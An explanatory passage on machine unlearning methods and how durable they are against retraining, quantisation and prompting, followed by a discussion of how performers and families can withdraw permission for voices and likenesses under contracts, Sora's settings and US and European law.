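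Suppose that training on the whole dataset costs $1 million and that the cost is proportional to the amount of data. With 20 shards, retraining one small model from the beginning costs $50,000. If each shard has 50 slices and the withdrawn record is in the last one, the developer repeats only the final step, for about $2,000. If the record is in the first slice, slicing saves nothing. The average over all positions is about $34,000. In general, *S* shards of *R* slices make removal up to (*R* + 1)*S*/2 times cheaper than full retraining, which is 510 times in this case. (*S* and *R* are plain numbers here, unlike in the definition.)

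The measured savings were far smaller. With the same 20 shards and 50 slices, unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as retraining for a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times for photographs of house numbers and 1.36 times for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The savings were smaller mainly because these tests involved 8, 18 and 39 withdrawals respectively. Eight records scattered at random fall in six or seven different shards on average, and 39 fall in about 17 of the 20, so the developer has to retrain most of the system. The actor's withdrawal alone could have the same effect if the company had scattered her recordings across the shards. The company would do better to keep each person's data in one shard.

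Accuracy also suffers, because each small model sees only a twentieth of the data. It fell by less than two percentage points on the two simpler tasks. On ImageNet, the share of pictures for which the right label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee doesn't cover those pictures. This might be acceptable for a speech company if it owned outright the recordings used to train the starting model.

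SISA also has to be in place before training begins. A company that trained one large model on everything has no saved weights from before the actor's recordings, unless it happened to add the recordings late in training. If it does have a series of saved weights, it must delete any saved after it added her slice, since those were trained on her recordings too.

### Editing a finished model

For models that already exist, developers mostly use approximate methods, which adjust the trained weights. Older methods of this kind estimate how the weights would have differed without the withdrawn data, adjust them to match, and add random noise to cover any error in the estimate. Achille and colleagues explain that for simple models this can come with a mathematical guarantee. For large neural networks, the estimate is too unreliable for such a guarantee, so developers have to measure the result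 by experiment. Adding more noise hides more of the error but makes the model less accurate.

The methods that researchers usually test on language models train the model a little further, with a different goal:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to make each passage in the training data more probable, and gradient ascent adjusts them to make the withdrawn passages less probable.
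- *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) does the same but eases off as it goes. It treats the withdrawn passage as an answer that people dislike, and compares its current probability with its probability in the original model.
- *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes what happens inside the model. While a language model reads a text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers, which later layers use. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless numbers for the withdrawn material, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with.

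Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, explain how gradient ascent differs from NPO. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it can go on lowering a passage's probability until the whole model deteriorates. NPO's adjustments weaken as the passage becomes less probable. Their force is proportional to σ(β*r*), where *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the passage's current probability to its original probability, β is a setting that the developer chooses, and σ is a function that falls towards zero as *r* becomes very negative. With β = 1, the adjustment has about 2% of its initial force once the passage is a hundredth as probable as it was.

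Developers usually add a second goal of keeping the model's behaviour unchanged on a "retain set" of other data. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, both methods destroyed the model when used without this second goal. The model scored zero on questions about the withdrawn news articles and also on questions about those it was supposed to keep.

None of the three comes with an ε or a δ. Developers judge them by how the model behaves afterwards, but models that behave similarly can have changed in quite different ways. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examined 12 methods on four language models by measuring how sensitive the weights were to different kinds of text before and after unlearning. On one of the models, three methods had changed almost nothing. RMU had changed the model's response to hazardous biology and cybersecurity text, as intended,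 but had changed its response to harmless text from the same fields nearly as much. By a standard measure, the model became about a hundred times worse at predicting the harmless text, but no worse at predicting general text. Removing the actor's voice might similarly leave a speech model unable to reproduce other narrators with her accent.

### How much comes back after further training

If a model has lost some knowledge, a little training on something else should not bring it back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this as a test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They split the facts to be forgotten into two groups, 80% and 20%, with as little overlap as possible, and make the model unlearn both. Then they train the model again on the larger group and ask it about the smaller one. The new training doesn't teach those answers, so a model that gives them must have kept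 them in its weights.

They ran the test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with questions about hazardous cybersecurity, hazardous biology and the dates of twentieth-century events. The table compares RMU with a combination of three techniques, including one that Xiao and colleagues developed. The last column gives the model's score after unlearning on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The original model scored 65.1.

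| Questions and method | Original accuracy (%) | After unlearning | After further training | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity, combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology, combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Dates, RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Dates, combination | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

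Immediately after unlearning, RMU and the combination appeared about equally good at removing the cybersecurity answers. But further training restored about 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 18% for the combination. RMU also did much more damage to general knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues explain this by where each method makes its changes. When a model reads related texts, most of the variation in its internal numbers lies along a few directions that the texts share, such as those that mark a passage as about viruses. Common unlearning methods make their changes mainly along these directions. Any later training on the same subject also acts mainly along them and reverses the changes. In a simplified mathematical model, later training reverses a share of about 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*) of the change along a given direction, where σ² is the variation along that direction, *T*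 is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. By the time training has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variation. The combination therefore avoids the main directions and makes its changes along the others.

Other work reaches a similar diagnosis. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, find that durability depends more on which weights a method changes than on how far it moves them. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, also avoid the directions that related texts share. To compare methods more fairly, they stop each one once it has disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text by a fixed amount. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answers to their biology questions an average probability of 16.0%. Within the limit, NPO lowered this only to 13.7%,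 and further training raised it to 14.8%. Their method lowered it to 2.0%, and further training raised it to 3.8%.

The same experiment shows that making removal more durable can weaken a model's general abilities. When Sondej and colleagues allowed their method to disturb the model thirty times as much, the probability after further training fell to 0.5%, but the general knowledge score dropped from 71 to 49. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a comparable trade-off in a model that handles both text and images. Training the model to reply that it doesn't know was the method that best resisted attempts to recover the information, but it left the model with an average score of only 35 on general abilities.

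People may also undo unlearning without trying. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated, harmless task can bring unlearned material back. Sondej and colleagues tested this with ordinary biology texts and unrelated encyclopedia articles and saw very little return, so the effect probably depends on the model and the method. Sometimes a conversation is enough to bring the material back. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), many methods that passed a test with single questions failed when the model was given earlier dialogue or prompted to correct itself. That evaluation used multiple-choice questions and two mid-sized models, but its results are a concern for hosted services too, because their users can talk to a model without having its weights.

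The better results are encouraging, but they come from particular tests. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that slowed a model's recovery of withdrawn material more than gradient ascent or NPO did when the model was trained on that material again. The model still did not resist relearning as well as one retrained without the material. A speech model that resisted all further training would not relearn withdrawn material, but it would also be useless to the audiobook publisher. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) argues that a method should leave the model able to learn new tasks while the old material stays forgotten.

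### Why compression can bring it back

Quantisation can restore unlearned material without any training, because it rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. Suppose the points are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.512 to 0.532. Both numbers round to 0.5, so the quantised model has the same weight as it would without unlearning. If the points are 0.01 apart, the numbers round to 0.51 and 0.53, and the change is preserved.

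Some small changes to a model's weights survive rounding. On a grid of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the boundary at 0.55 and rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the weights are spread evenly, a move of 0.02 crosses a boundary about one time in five. But the changes in real models are much smaller. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), common unlearning methods change each weight of an eight-billion-weight Llama model by around 0.000001, while the steps of a widely used 4-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. At that size, only about one change in 840 would cross a boundary.

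Zhang and colleagues discovered the effect in 2024. Averaged over the methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities, unlearned models kept 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Quantisation to 8 bits made little difference because its grid is sixteen times finer. One of their tests measured how closely a model could continue passages from the Harry Potter novels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

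| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After gradient ascent with a retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

At full precision the unlearned model looks slightly better than the retrained one. When both are quantised to 4 bits, the unlearned model can reproduce most of what the original could, while the retrained model hardly changes. Quantisation adds no information about the novels, so the unlearned model must have kept what it reproduces.

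The weights move so little because developers are trying not to damage the model. Unlearning experiments typically adjust weights in steps at least ten times smaller than those of ordinary training. Larger steps survive rounding better but do more harm to the rest of the model. The usual solution in 2026 is to change fewer weights by larger amounts. *Forgetting That Sticks* shows that if a method concentrates the same overall change in a fraction *f* of the weights, each of them moves 1/√*f* times as far. If only one weight in 10,000 changes, it moves a hundred times as far. This would still be too little in the Llama example, so the method also sets a minimum size for each change.

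Several such methods now survive 4-bit quantisation reasonably well. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) does so by changing about 0.1% of the weights. *KUDA* (2026), which like RMU works on the model's internal numbers, found no consistent return of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) change only the layers that respond strongly to the withdrawn material and weakly to the rest. On a small Llama model, their method reduced a memorisation score from 58 to about 12, but the score was 24 after 4-bit quantisation, so some of the material returned. Of the six alternatives they tested at 4 bits, one also scored 24 and the rest scored between 37 and 59. Ranjan and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee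 of erasure.

The stranger in the audiobook example quantised the actor's voice just to make it run on his laptop. If the company had released an unlearned model that was vulnerable in this way, he could have brought her voice back by accident. The company would not have noticed if it had tested only the full-precision version. These experiments used language models, so the figures may be different for speech, but quantising any model involves the same rounding.

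### The edited file and the old copies

All these tests apply only to the file that the developer edited. In the definition, U takes the old weights and returns new ones, leaving the old weights unchanged. Better methods may fix the failures described above, but they can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded. Even with ε and δ both at zero, the stranger still has a model that learned from the actor.

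| | Only the company has the old weights | Other people have them too |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning is complete | Her influence is gone once the company deletes the old weights and their backups | The new version is free of her influence, but the old copies are not |
| Unlearning is incomplete | Users may recover some of it through prompts, or through fine-tuning if the company offers it | Anyone with an old copy has the voice without having to recover it |

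Durability tests matter less when people already have the old weights, because someone who wants the actor's voice can use those and has no reason to attack the new ones. Durable unlearning is therefore most valuable before a model's first release, when the edited version is the only one outsiders will ever get. Sondej and colleagues make this argument for open-weight models, whose developers can't go back and repair a shallow edit. After a release, durable unlearning protects the actor only from people who take the new version and never had the old one.

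Incomplete unlearning may be good enough for some purposes on a hosted model. The company can filter the model's output, prevent customers from fine-tuning the model, and repeat the unlearning when a better method appears. These measures don't remove the influence of her recordings, as the standard definition of unlearning requires, but they may stop customers from hearing her voice.

Fine-tunes and merges made from the old weights inherit whatever those weights had learned, and the company's new release doesn't change them. The company could publish its edit as a separate file of changes, but each person with a derived version would have to choose to apply it, and it might not work on weights that fine-tuning or merging has changed. A new release can also reveal what the company removed, because anyone with both versions can compare their output.

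### Can anyone unlearn a voice or a manner?

The definition starts from a list of records, but a withdrawal may not be about records. The actor can list the recordings she made for the company, but she may really want the model to stop sounding like her. The publisher might want to withdraw the talking guide's whole persona, including its chatty, slightly old-fashioned manner.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining" from "unlearning". Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, aiming for a model trained without them. Unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour, so the aim is a model trained without any example of it, including examples that nobody listed. In their terms, most requests under privacy law are for untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge or an artistic style is unlearning.

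Untraining may do little for the actor if her recordings have low memorisation scores. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model gets it right when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. Suppose a general speech model reads a line in a convincing version of her voice 90% of the time if it learned from her recording of that line, and 88% of the time if it didn't, because it also learned from her other recordings and from similar speakers. The score for that recording is 0.02. If removing all the withdrawn recordings together would also make very little difference, the unchanged model is already close to perfectly untrained. The company could truthfully say that it had met the definition of untraining, even though she would hear no difference.

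To remove the voice itself, the company would have to specify everything in the training data that counts as an example of it, including radio interviews she gave, pirated audiobooks and synthetic speech from the published clone. It is less clear whether recordings of her sister or an impressionist would count. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers often can't list every example, and that a partial list doesn't determine which concept to remove. Five hundred recordings of the actor could be examples of her voice, of Scottish women reading fiction, or of good studio sound. The paper also cites experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

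Developers can narrow what unlearning removes by specifying what should stay. Sondej and colleagues tried to remove two tendencies from language models: sycophancy, which is flattering people and agreeing with whatever they say, and a willingness to help with animal abuse. They paired each bad example with an acceptable one that had the same prompt or a similar context, so that the difference between the two showed what to remove. With just ten examples of animal abuse, their method achieved more than half of its maximum effect. A company could do something similar for the actor by pairing her recordings with the same sentences read by comparable narrators.

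The effect was much less durable than for facts, however. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of each word (or part of a word) in a harmful reply about animals fell from about 0.20 to 0.13, but further training brought it back to 0.18. Because these probabilities multiply over a reply, Sondej and colleagues calculate that a reply of fifty such pieces would have only about 0.1% of its original probability. But this is the probability of one exact reply, and a model can express the same tendency in many other words. Likewise, the guide can express its persona without repeating any particular sentence.

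A voice is probably easier to specify than a manner, because speaker-recognition software can measure how closely two recordings match. Chatty, slightly old-fashioned writing comes from many sources, and if the company removed all of it, the model would lose a way of speaking that other people use and want. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts that come from an identifiable part of the training data, and exclude general abilities that arise from many different examples. The guide's manner seems closer to such an ability. Much of it also came from the system prompt, and a model that can follow instructions about tone will adopt the manner again when somebody pastes the paragraph back in.

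The actor might do better to ask for a test of the model's output. The test could require, for example, that listeners and speaker-recognition software identify her no more often than they would with a model that was never trained on her recordings. The company could run this test without first finding every recording of her voice. But it would have to repeat the test after quantisation and some further training, because a model can pass at first and still have her voice in its weights.

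## Withdrawing permission for a voice, a face or a character

A company can imitate someone without training a model on her. It can store a recording of her and give it to the model each time, or it can describe her in words. The method determines what the company has to remove when she withdraws permission.

### A recording, an adapter or a description

Some speech models can imitate a speaker who was not in their training data. An audiobook company using such a model stores a short recording of an actor, which the model takes as input along with the book's text. Her voice never changes the model's weights, so the company can withdraw it by deleting the recording and any speaker embedding made from it. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that describes the voice. Many such systems convert the recording into an embedding and then use only that, so a company that deleted the audio but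 kept the embedding could still produce her voice.

A stored recording is also easy to replace. The model may need only a few seconds of clear speech, and an actor with audiobooks on sale has published many hours of it.

Training an adapter in the usual LoRA form leaves each original table of weights, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model works with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The company can delete *B* and *A* and have the original model back. But developers often merge an adapter into the model, saving only the sum *W* + *BA*. The company can reverse this if it kept either *W* or the adapter. Someone who has only the merged weights can't tell which part of each number came from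 the actor.

When a character is defined by a description in words, deleting the description does little to remove the character. The publisher can delete its talking guide's system prompt, but someone who has talked to the guide without seeing the prompt can write a new one with much the same effect, as people do when they try to recreate a retired chatbot.

Sometimes the description is just a famous name. A prompt for Martin Luther King Jr. works because the model learned from its training data how he looked and sounded. His likeness is in the weights, so the developer has to filter requests for it or try to make the model unlearn it.

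| Form | What the company has to delete | What someone needs to recreate it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored recording | The recording and any embedding | A few seconds of her speech |
| Adapter | The adapter and all weights merged with it | Recordings of her and some training |
| Description | A paragraph of text | A similar paragraph |

### Sora's characters

OpenAI's Sora app, which made short videos with sound from written prompts, gave people unusually detailed control over their own likeness. A user could record her face and voice as a "cameo", later renamed a "character", for other people to put in their videos. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings for who could use it: only the owner, people she approved, mutual followers, or everyone. She could also add instructions, for example that her character should never appear in political content.

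She could revoke access at any time, as OpenAI promised from the start in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). She could also see every video that included her character, even other users' unpublished drafts, and use a separate control to delete any of them. By contrast, the voice actor would have to persuade the publisher or a court before anyone deleted a file that the publisher had made with her voice.

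OpenAI could offer this because it ran the model and stored the videos. It also seems to have stored characters as references. In the forum thread *Is the Sora2 API still working?*, a user explains how this worked in the API, which let other companies' programs use Sora. A developer uploaded a short video, received an ID for the character and included that ID in later requests. If the app worked the same way, OpenAI could withdraw a character by disabling its ID, without retraining the model. For pets, objects and invented personas, the app combined a reference with a description. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* reports that a few seconds of footage were enough, and that the user could then describe how the character should behave.

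Exported copies were harder to control. OpenAI did not let users download drafts that contained someone else's character, but it did let them download published videos with a watermark. Once a video was on a phone or another website, the character's owner could no longer delete that copy through Sora. OpenAI said in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that its internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. This might help the owner prove where a copy came from, but she would still have to ask the other website to remove it.

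The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let everyone use his likeness on Sora, and Rosenberg reports in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that it attracted more than a billion views in six days. Paul was an OpenAI investor, and he was joking when he threatened to sue people over the sillier videos. Someone who seriously regretted the same choice after a week could have prevented new videos and deleted those on Sora, but could not have deleted the copies people had saved.

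By March 2026, OpenAI also let users make videos from photographs of family and friends if the users declared that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters. But a friend in a photograph had no character of her own to revoke, and she relied on the uploader to have asked for her consent. She could report a video only if she found out about it.

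OpenAI published its account of these protections on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it would close Sora. It wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora used a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promised to permanently delete "any data associated with your use of Sora" after any final period for exporting content. This should cover stored faces and voices, but OpenAI did not mention them separately or give a date for the deletion.

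Sora's closure did more to stop future use than any single revocation could, because nobody could use anyone's character in the app again. That included Disney's characters, which a deal with OpenAI was to bring to Sora. Field (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that OpenAI was winding down the $1 billion deal and had dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. But people also lost the app in which they could find and delete videos of themselves. OpenAI was advising users to export their content as soon as possible, which probably increased the number of copies outside its control.

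### What performers' contracts allow

Professional performers usually rely on contracts rather than an app's settings. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice performers, made an agreement with the AI voice company Replica Studios that covers synthetic voices for video games. The agreement requires the performer's consent and lets her opt out of continued use of her digital double in new works. The voice can presumably stay in a game that already includes it, but a sequel would count as a new work.

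*New agreement gives actors control over AI voice replication* describes the union's agreement with Narrativ, a marketplace for synthetic voices in advertising. The performer can review and approve every commercial use, and the brand must send her details of the product and a draft of the advertisement. She rarely needs to withdraw permission under this arrangement because she can refuse the next advertisement if she dislikes it.

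Approving each use works well for advertisements, because a brand makes a limited number and can wait for approval. It would not work for the publisher's talking guide, which produces new sentences whenever a customer asks a question. The actor could approve the guide's purpose and general rules, but she could not review every reply in advance.

An opt-out from new works does not require anyone to delete the trained voice, and neither does a right to refuse an advertisement. The Replica agreement includes terms on storing replicas securely, but the union's agreement with the film and television studios does not. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* instead refers members to state laws on personal information. According to the bulletin, a new company would also need members' consent for any future use of a replica. This legal protection is useful, but the new company might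 already have the files.

To deal properly with the end of the permission, a contract would have to name the recordings, embeddings, adapters and merged weights that the company must delete. It would also have to bar the company from training its general model on the actor's recordings while the permission lasts, since deleting those files would not undo the training.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

A contract is less useful if the company can no longer pay or has lied about who it is. In 2019 and 2020, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. The buyers used pseudonyms but were employees or founders of Lovo, a company that sold synthetic voices. The actors say the buyers told them that Lehrman's recordings were for research and that Sage's were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lovo then sold clones of their voices to its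 subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", as the law firm Skadden reports in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025).

Lehrman and Sage sued on behalf of a proposed class of people in their position and made sixteen claims. In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken let the claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity go ahead, but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). The right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity, matters for voices because American copyright in a sound recording doesn't prevent someone from making a new recording that imitates it. An actor who owns the copyright in all her recordings could therefore still have no copyright claim over a clone that reads new sentences.

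The actors filed a revised complaint at the end of that month, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the case, and Oetken planned a hearing for 16 June 2026. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken stayed the case on 28 May, so the hearing did not go ahead as planned. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

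The bankruptcy leaves the actors in a difficult position even if they have a good case. They may have to share with other creditors whatever money the trustee raises. If the voice models are among Lovo's assets, the trustee might sell them to a company that has promised Lehrman and Sage nothing. The actors could still assert their right of publicity against the buyer, but they would have to identify it and perhaps bring a new case. An actor who wants to avoid this should ask for deletion while the company still exists, though Lehrman and Sage could not have done so before discovering the clones.

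### A likeness as property

American states often treat a person's likeness as property she can license. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended an older property right in names and faces to voices, and people can license this right or transfer it completely. An actor who transferred all her rights in her voice would have no permission left to withdraw.

California and New York concentrate on unfair contracts. Under a California law in force since 2025, a contract term allowing a digital replica of a performer is unenforceable if the replica would replace work she would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, and she had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for her. New York has a similar rule. Neither law helps a performer who understood exactly what she was permitting and later regretted it.

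The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a national right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill is still worth examining because its rules about the end of a permission are unusually clear.

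Under the committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the right is property, but people cannot transfer it while they are alive or lose it through their own bankruptcy. They can only license it, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. A licence from a living adult is valid for at most ten years. One from a child is valid for at most five, needs a court's approval and ends when the child turns eighteen. These limits don't apply to licences under a union agreement that covers digital replicas, and the bill would not affect licences that people signed before it became law.

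Suppose the voice actor signs a ten-year licence under these rules and it runs out:

- The publisher can go on selling audiobooks that it made with her synthetic voice during the licence, on the terms she agreed to.
- The speech company can't keep offering the voice model to the public. The bill covers products designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of a particular person.
- The company can keep offering its general speech model, even though that model could imitate her from a recording.
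- The stranger with the quantised copy can listen to it at home, because liability requires making a replica or such a product available to the public.

A business that is not an online service is liable only if it knows that a replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoids finding out. A letter from the actor could therefore matter legally even where it has no technical effect, because the recipient could no longer claim not to know.

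To leave after two years, she needs a term in her contract that allows it, because the ten-year limit gives her no right to leave early.

Trendacosta (2026) opposes the bill in *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Her worry about censorship seems especially relevant to expired licences. A website that receives a complaint about a synthetic audiobook can't tell from listening whether the publisher made it before or after the licence ended. The safest response is to remove it, even if the publisher was entitled to sell it.

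The best argument for a fixed-term property right is that other people rely on the permission. Suppose a studio spends two years making an animated film with an actor's synthetic voice in the leading role. If she could withdraw permission after the premiere, the studio would have to replace her voice throughout or stop showing the film, and everyone else who worked on it would suffer too. She could also threaten to withdraw to get a higher fee. A studio that foresaw this would offer less for a synthetic voice or choose another performer. Actors who would never have withdrawn would also lose income, because the studio couldn't tell who they were.

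### A likeness as a personal right

Some European laws give more weight to a change of mind. Under a 1982 Spanish law on honour, privacy and one's own image, people can revoke consent to the use of their image at any time, but they must pay for the damage this causes, including damage to justified expectations. French authors can similarly withdraw a book, even after publication, if they compensate the publisher first. If they later decide to publish it, they must offer it to the same publisher on the original terms. This makes it difficult to use the right as a bargaining tactic, which answers part of the studio's objection.

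In 2025, Denmark's government proposed combining the two traditions by adding a rule to the Copyright Act that would protect everyone, not just artists, from realistic digital imitations published without their consent. The protection would last until fifty years after the person's death. Such a rule would require people to ask first, but a court would still have to determine what happens when someone consents and later withdraws that consent.

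The best argument for a personal right rests on how the law treats human performances. If the actor agrees to narrate ten books and walks out after six, a court can make her pay damages, but it generally won't force her to narrate the other four. With a synthetic voice, the publisher can produce those four without her, so a permanent licence takes away the freedom to stop that she would have had in the studio. Unlike someone who sells a house, she also can't leave her voice behind, because friends and future employers will go on associating her with whatever it says.

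Compensation makes this right fairer to the publisher but harder for her to use. Suppose she received £20,000 for five years and withdraws after two. Returning the fee for the remaining three years would cost her £12,000. If the publisher spent £60,000 building its guide around her voice, a rule that covers all its losses might make her owe much more, which few narrators could afford. But if she owed only the £12,000, the publisher would bear most of the loss. A long notice period might reduce the loss for both, because the publisher could look for another voice while the guide was still running.

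The two approaches are closer than they appear, because the studio's argument is much stronger for finished work than for new output. The studio relied on the actor's permission to make the film and can't easily change the film now. The talking guide produces new speech every day, and the publisher can switch to another voice with far less waste. A reasonable rule would let finished works stay in circulation and let the actor stop new speech after a notice period, with compensation for the publisher's unavoidable costs. The Replica agreement similarly lets performers opt out of new works.

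This compromise has two weaknesses. The performer may object most to a finished work, such as a political advertisement she agreed to and now finds shameful. Every audiobook that stays on sale also gives strangers hours of clean speech they can use to clone her voice again. The law can prohibit them from publishing the result, but it can't prevent them from getting recordings of her voice while the audiobook is available.

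### When families object after a death

OpenAI's video app Sora let users depict dead celebrities without asking anyone's permission. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. doing and saying things he never did. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of King after his daughter Bernice King complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). It also said that estates could ask it not to use someone's likeness. According to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI also restricted videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, but only after protests from families' estates and an actors' union.

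Rosenberg objects that this makes families search for misuse and request its removal, when the company could have prevented it. Treating their objection as a withdrawal is also odd. When someone withdraws consent she really gave, what people did before then remains legitimate. King never gave his consent, so there is no reason to assume that the videos were acceptable until his daughter complained. An opt-out that applies only from the date of the request treats the company as if it had permission before then.

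If Sora had been an open-weight model, King's family could have asked websites to remove particular videos, but people could have kept making new ones from his name alone.

It's also not obvious who should decide. Under property law, the decision belongs to whoever inherited or bought the right. California, for instance, protects the likeness of well-known people for seventy years after death and lets them leave the right to someone in a will. But an heir might license a replica that the dead person would have hated, and a daughter who did not inherit the right could not stop it. If close relatives could always object, one might block a film that the rest supported. A performer can reduce the risk of such disputes by leaving written instructions, though someone who died decades ago could hardly have known to leave any.

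Giving families a property right can also put pressure on those who want no replicas. Under the NO FAKES bill, the right lasts ten years after death. The owner can then renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of seventy years, but only by showing authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee added that keeping an old recording or film on sale counts as such use. This would help King's estate, whose right could last until 2038, and the family of a narrator whose audiobooks were still available. The family of someone who never performed in public would probably have nothing on sale, so it would have to start using her voice or face in public to keep its right to refuse replicas.

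## Takedowns, recalls and bans on possession

Families who objected to Sora's videos could complain to one company. Once strangers are sharing files that contain a person's voice or face, getting them removed requires rules that apply to those strangers or to the websites they use. Most existing rules apply to hosts, the websites that store files for other people. Some apply to suppliers, who make a model or distribute it. A new British offence would apply to people who merely keep a certain kind of model, but it was not yet in force as of August 2026, according to the government's website.

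### Copyright notices

Meta's complaint about LLaMA and Anthropic's about Claude Code both used a procedure from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. The law protects a host from damages for infringing files its users upload if, among other conditions, the host promptly removes them after a proper complaint. A host may ignore the complaint but then risks a lawsuit, so most hosts remove the file first and leave the dispute to the two sides.

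Suppose a stranger uploads a copy of the actor's voice model to Hugging Face, and the speech company wants it removed:

1. The company sends a notice that identifies its work and the location of the file. It declares that it believes in good faith that the upload is unauthorised and, under penalty of perjury, that it is entitled to act for the copyright owner.
2. Hugging Face removes the file and tells the uploader.
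3. The uploader can send a counter-notice. He gives his name, address and telephone number, declares under penalty of perjury that he believes the removal was a mistake, and accepts the jurisdiction of an American federal court.
4. Hugging Face forwards the counter-notice to the company and restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the company sues him first.

The company can probably use this procedure even though the courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, because it only needs an honest belief that the upload infringes. It would owe damages for a knowing misrepresentation, but not for being wrong about an open question of law. The uploader may have a good defense, but to raise it he has to identify himself and risk a lawsuit, so someone who uploaded under a pseudonym will often not contest the removal. Even if he replies, the file stays offline for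 at least two weeks, which is a long time for a model that people are excited about.

The procedure is less useful to the actor. If she owns the copyright in her recordings, she can send a notice when a website posts them. But she probably has no copyright claim over the clone, so she would have to persuade the speech company to send one.

### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

A person shown in an intimate image can get it removed without owning the copyright. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a complaints procedure. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.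 The Act has no counter-notice procedure, unlike the DMCA, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith.

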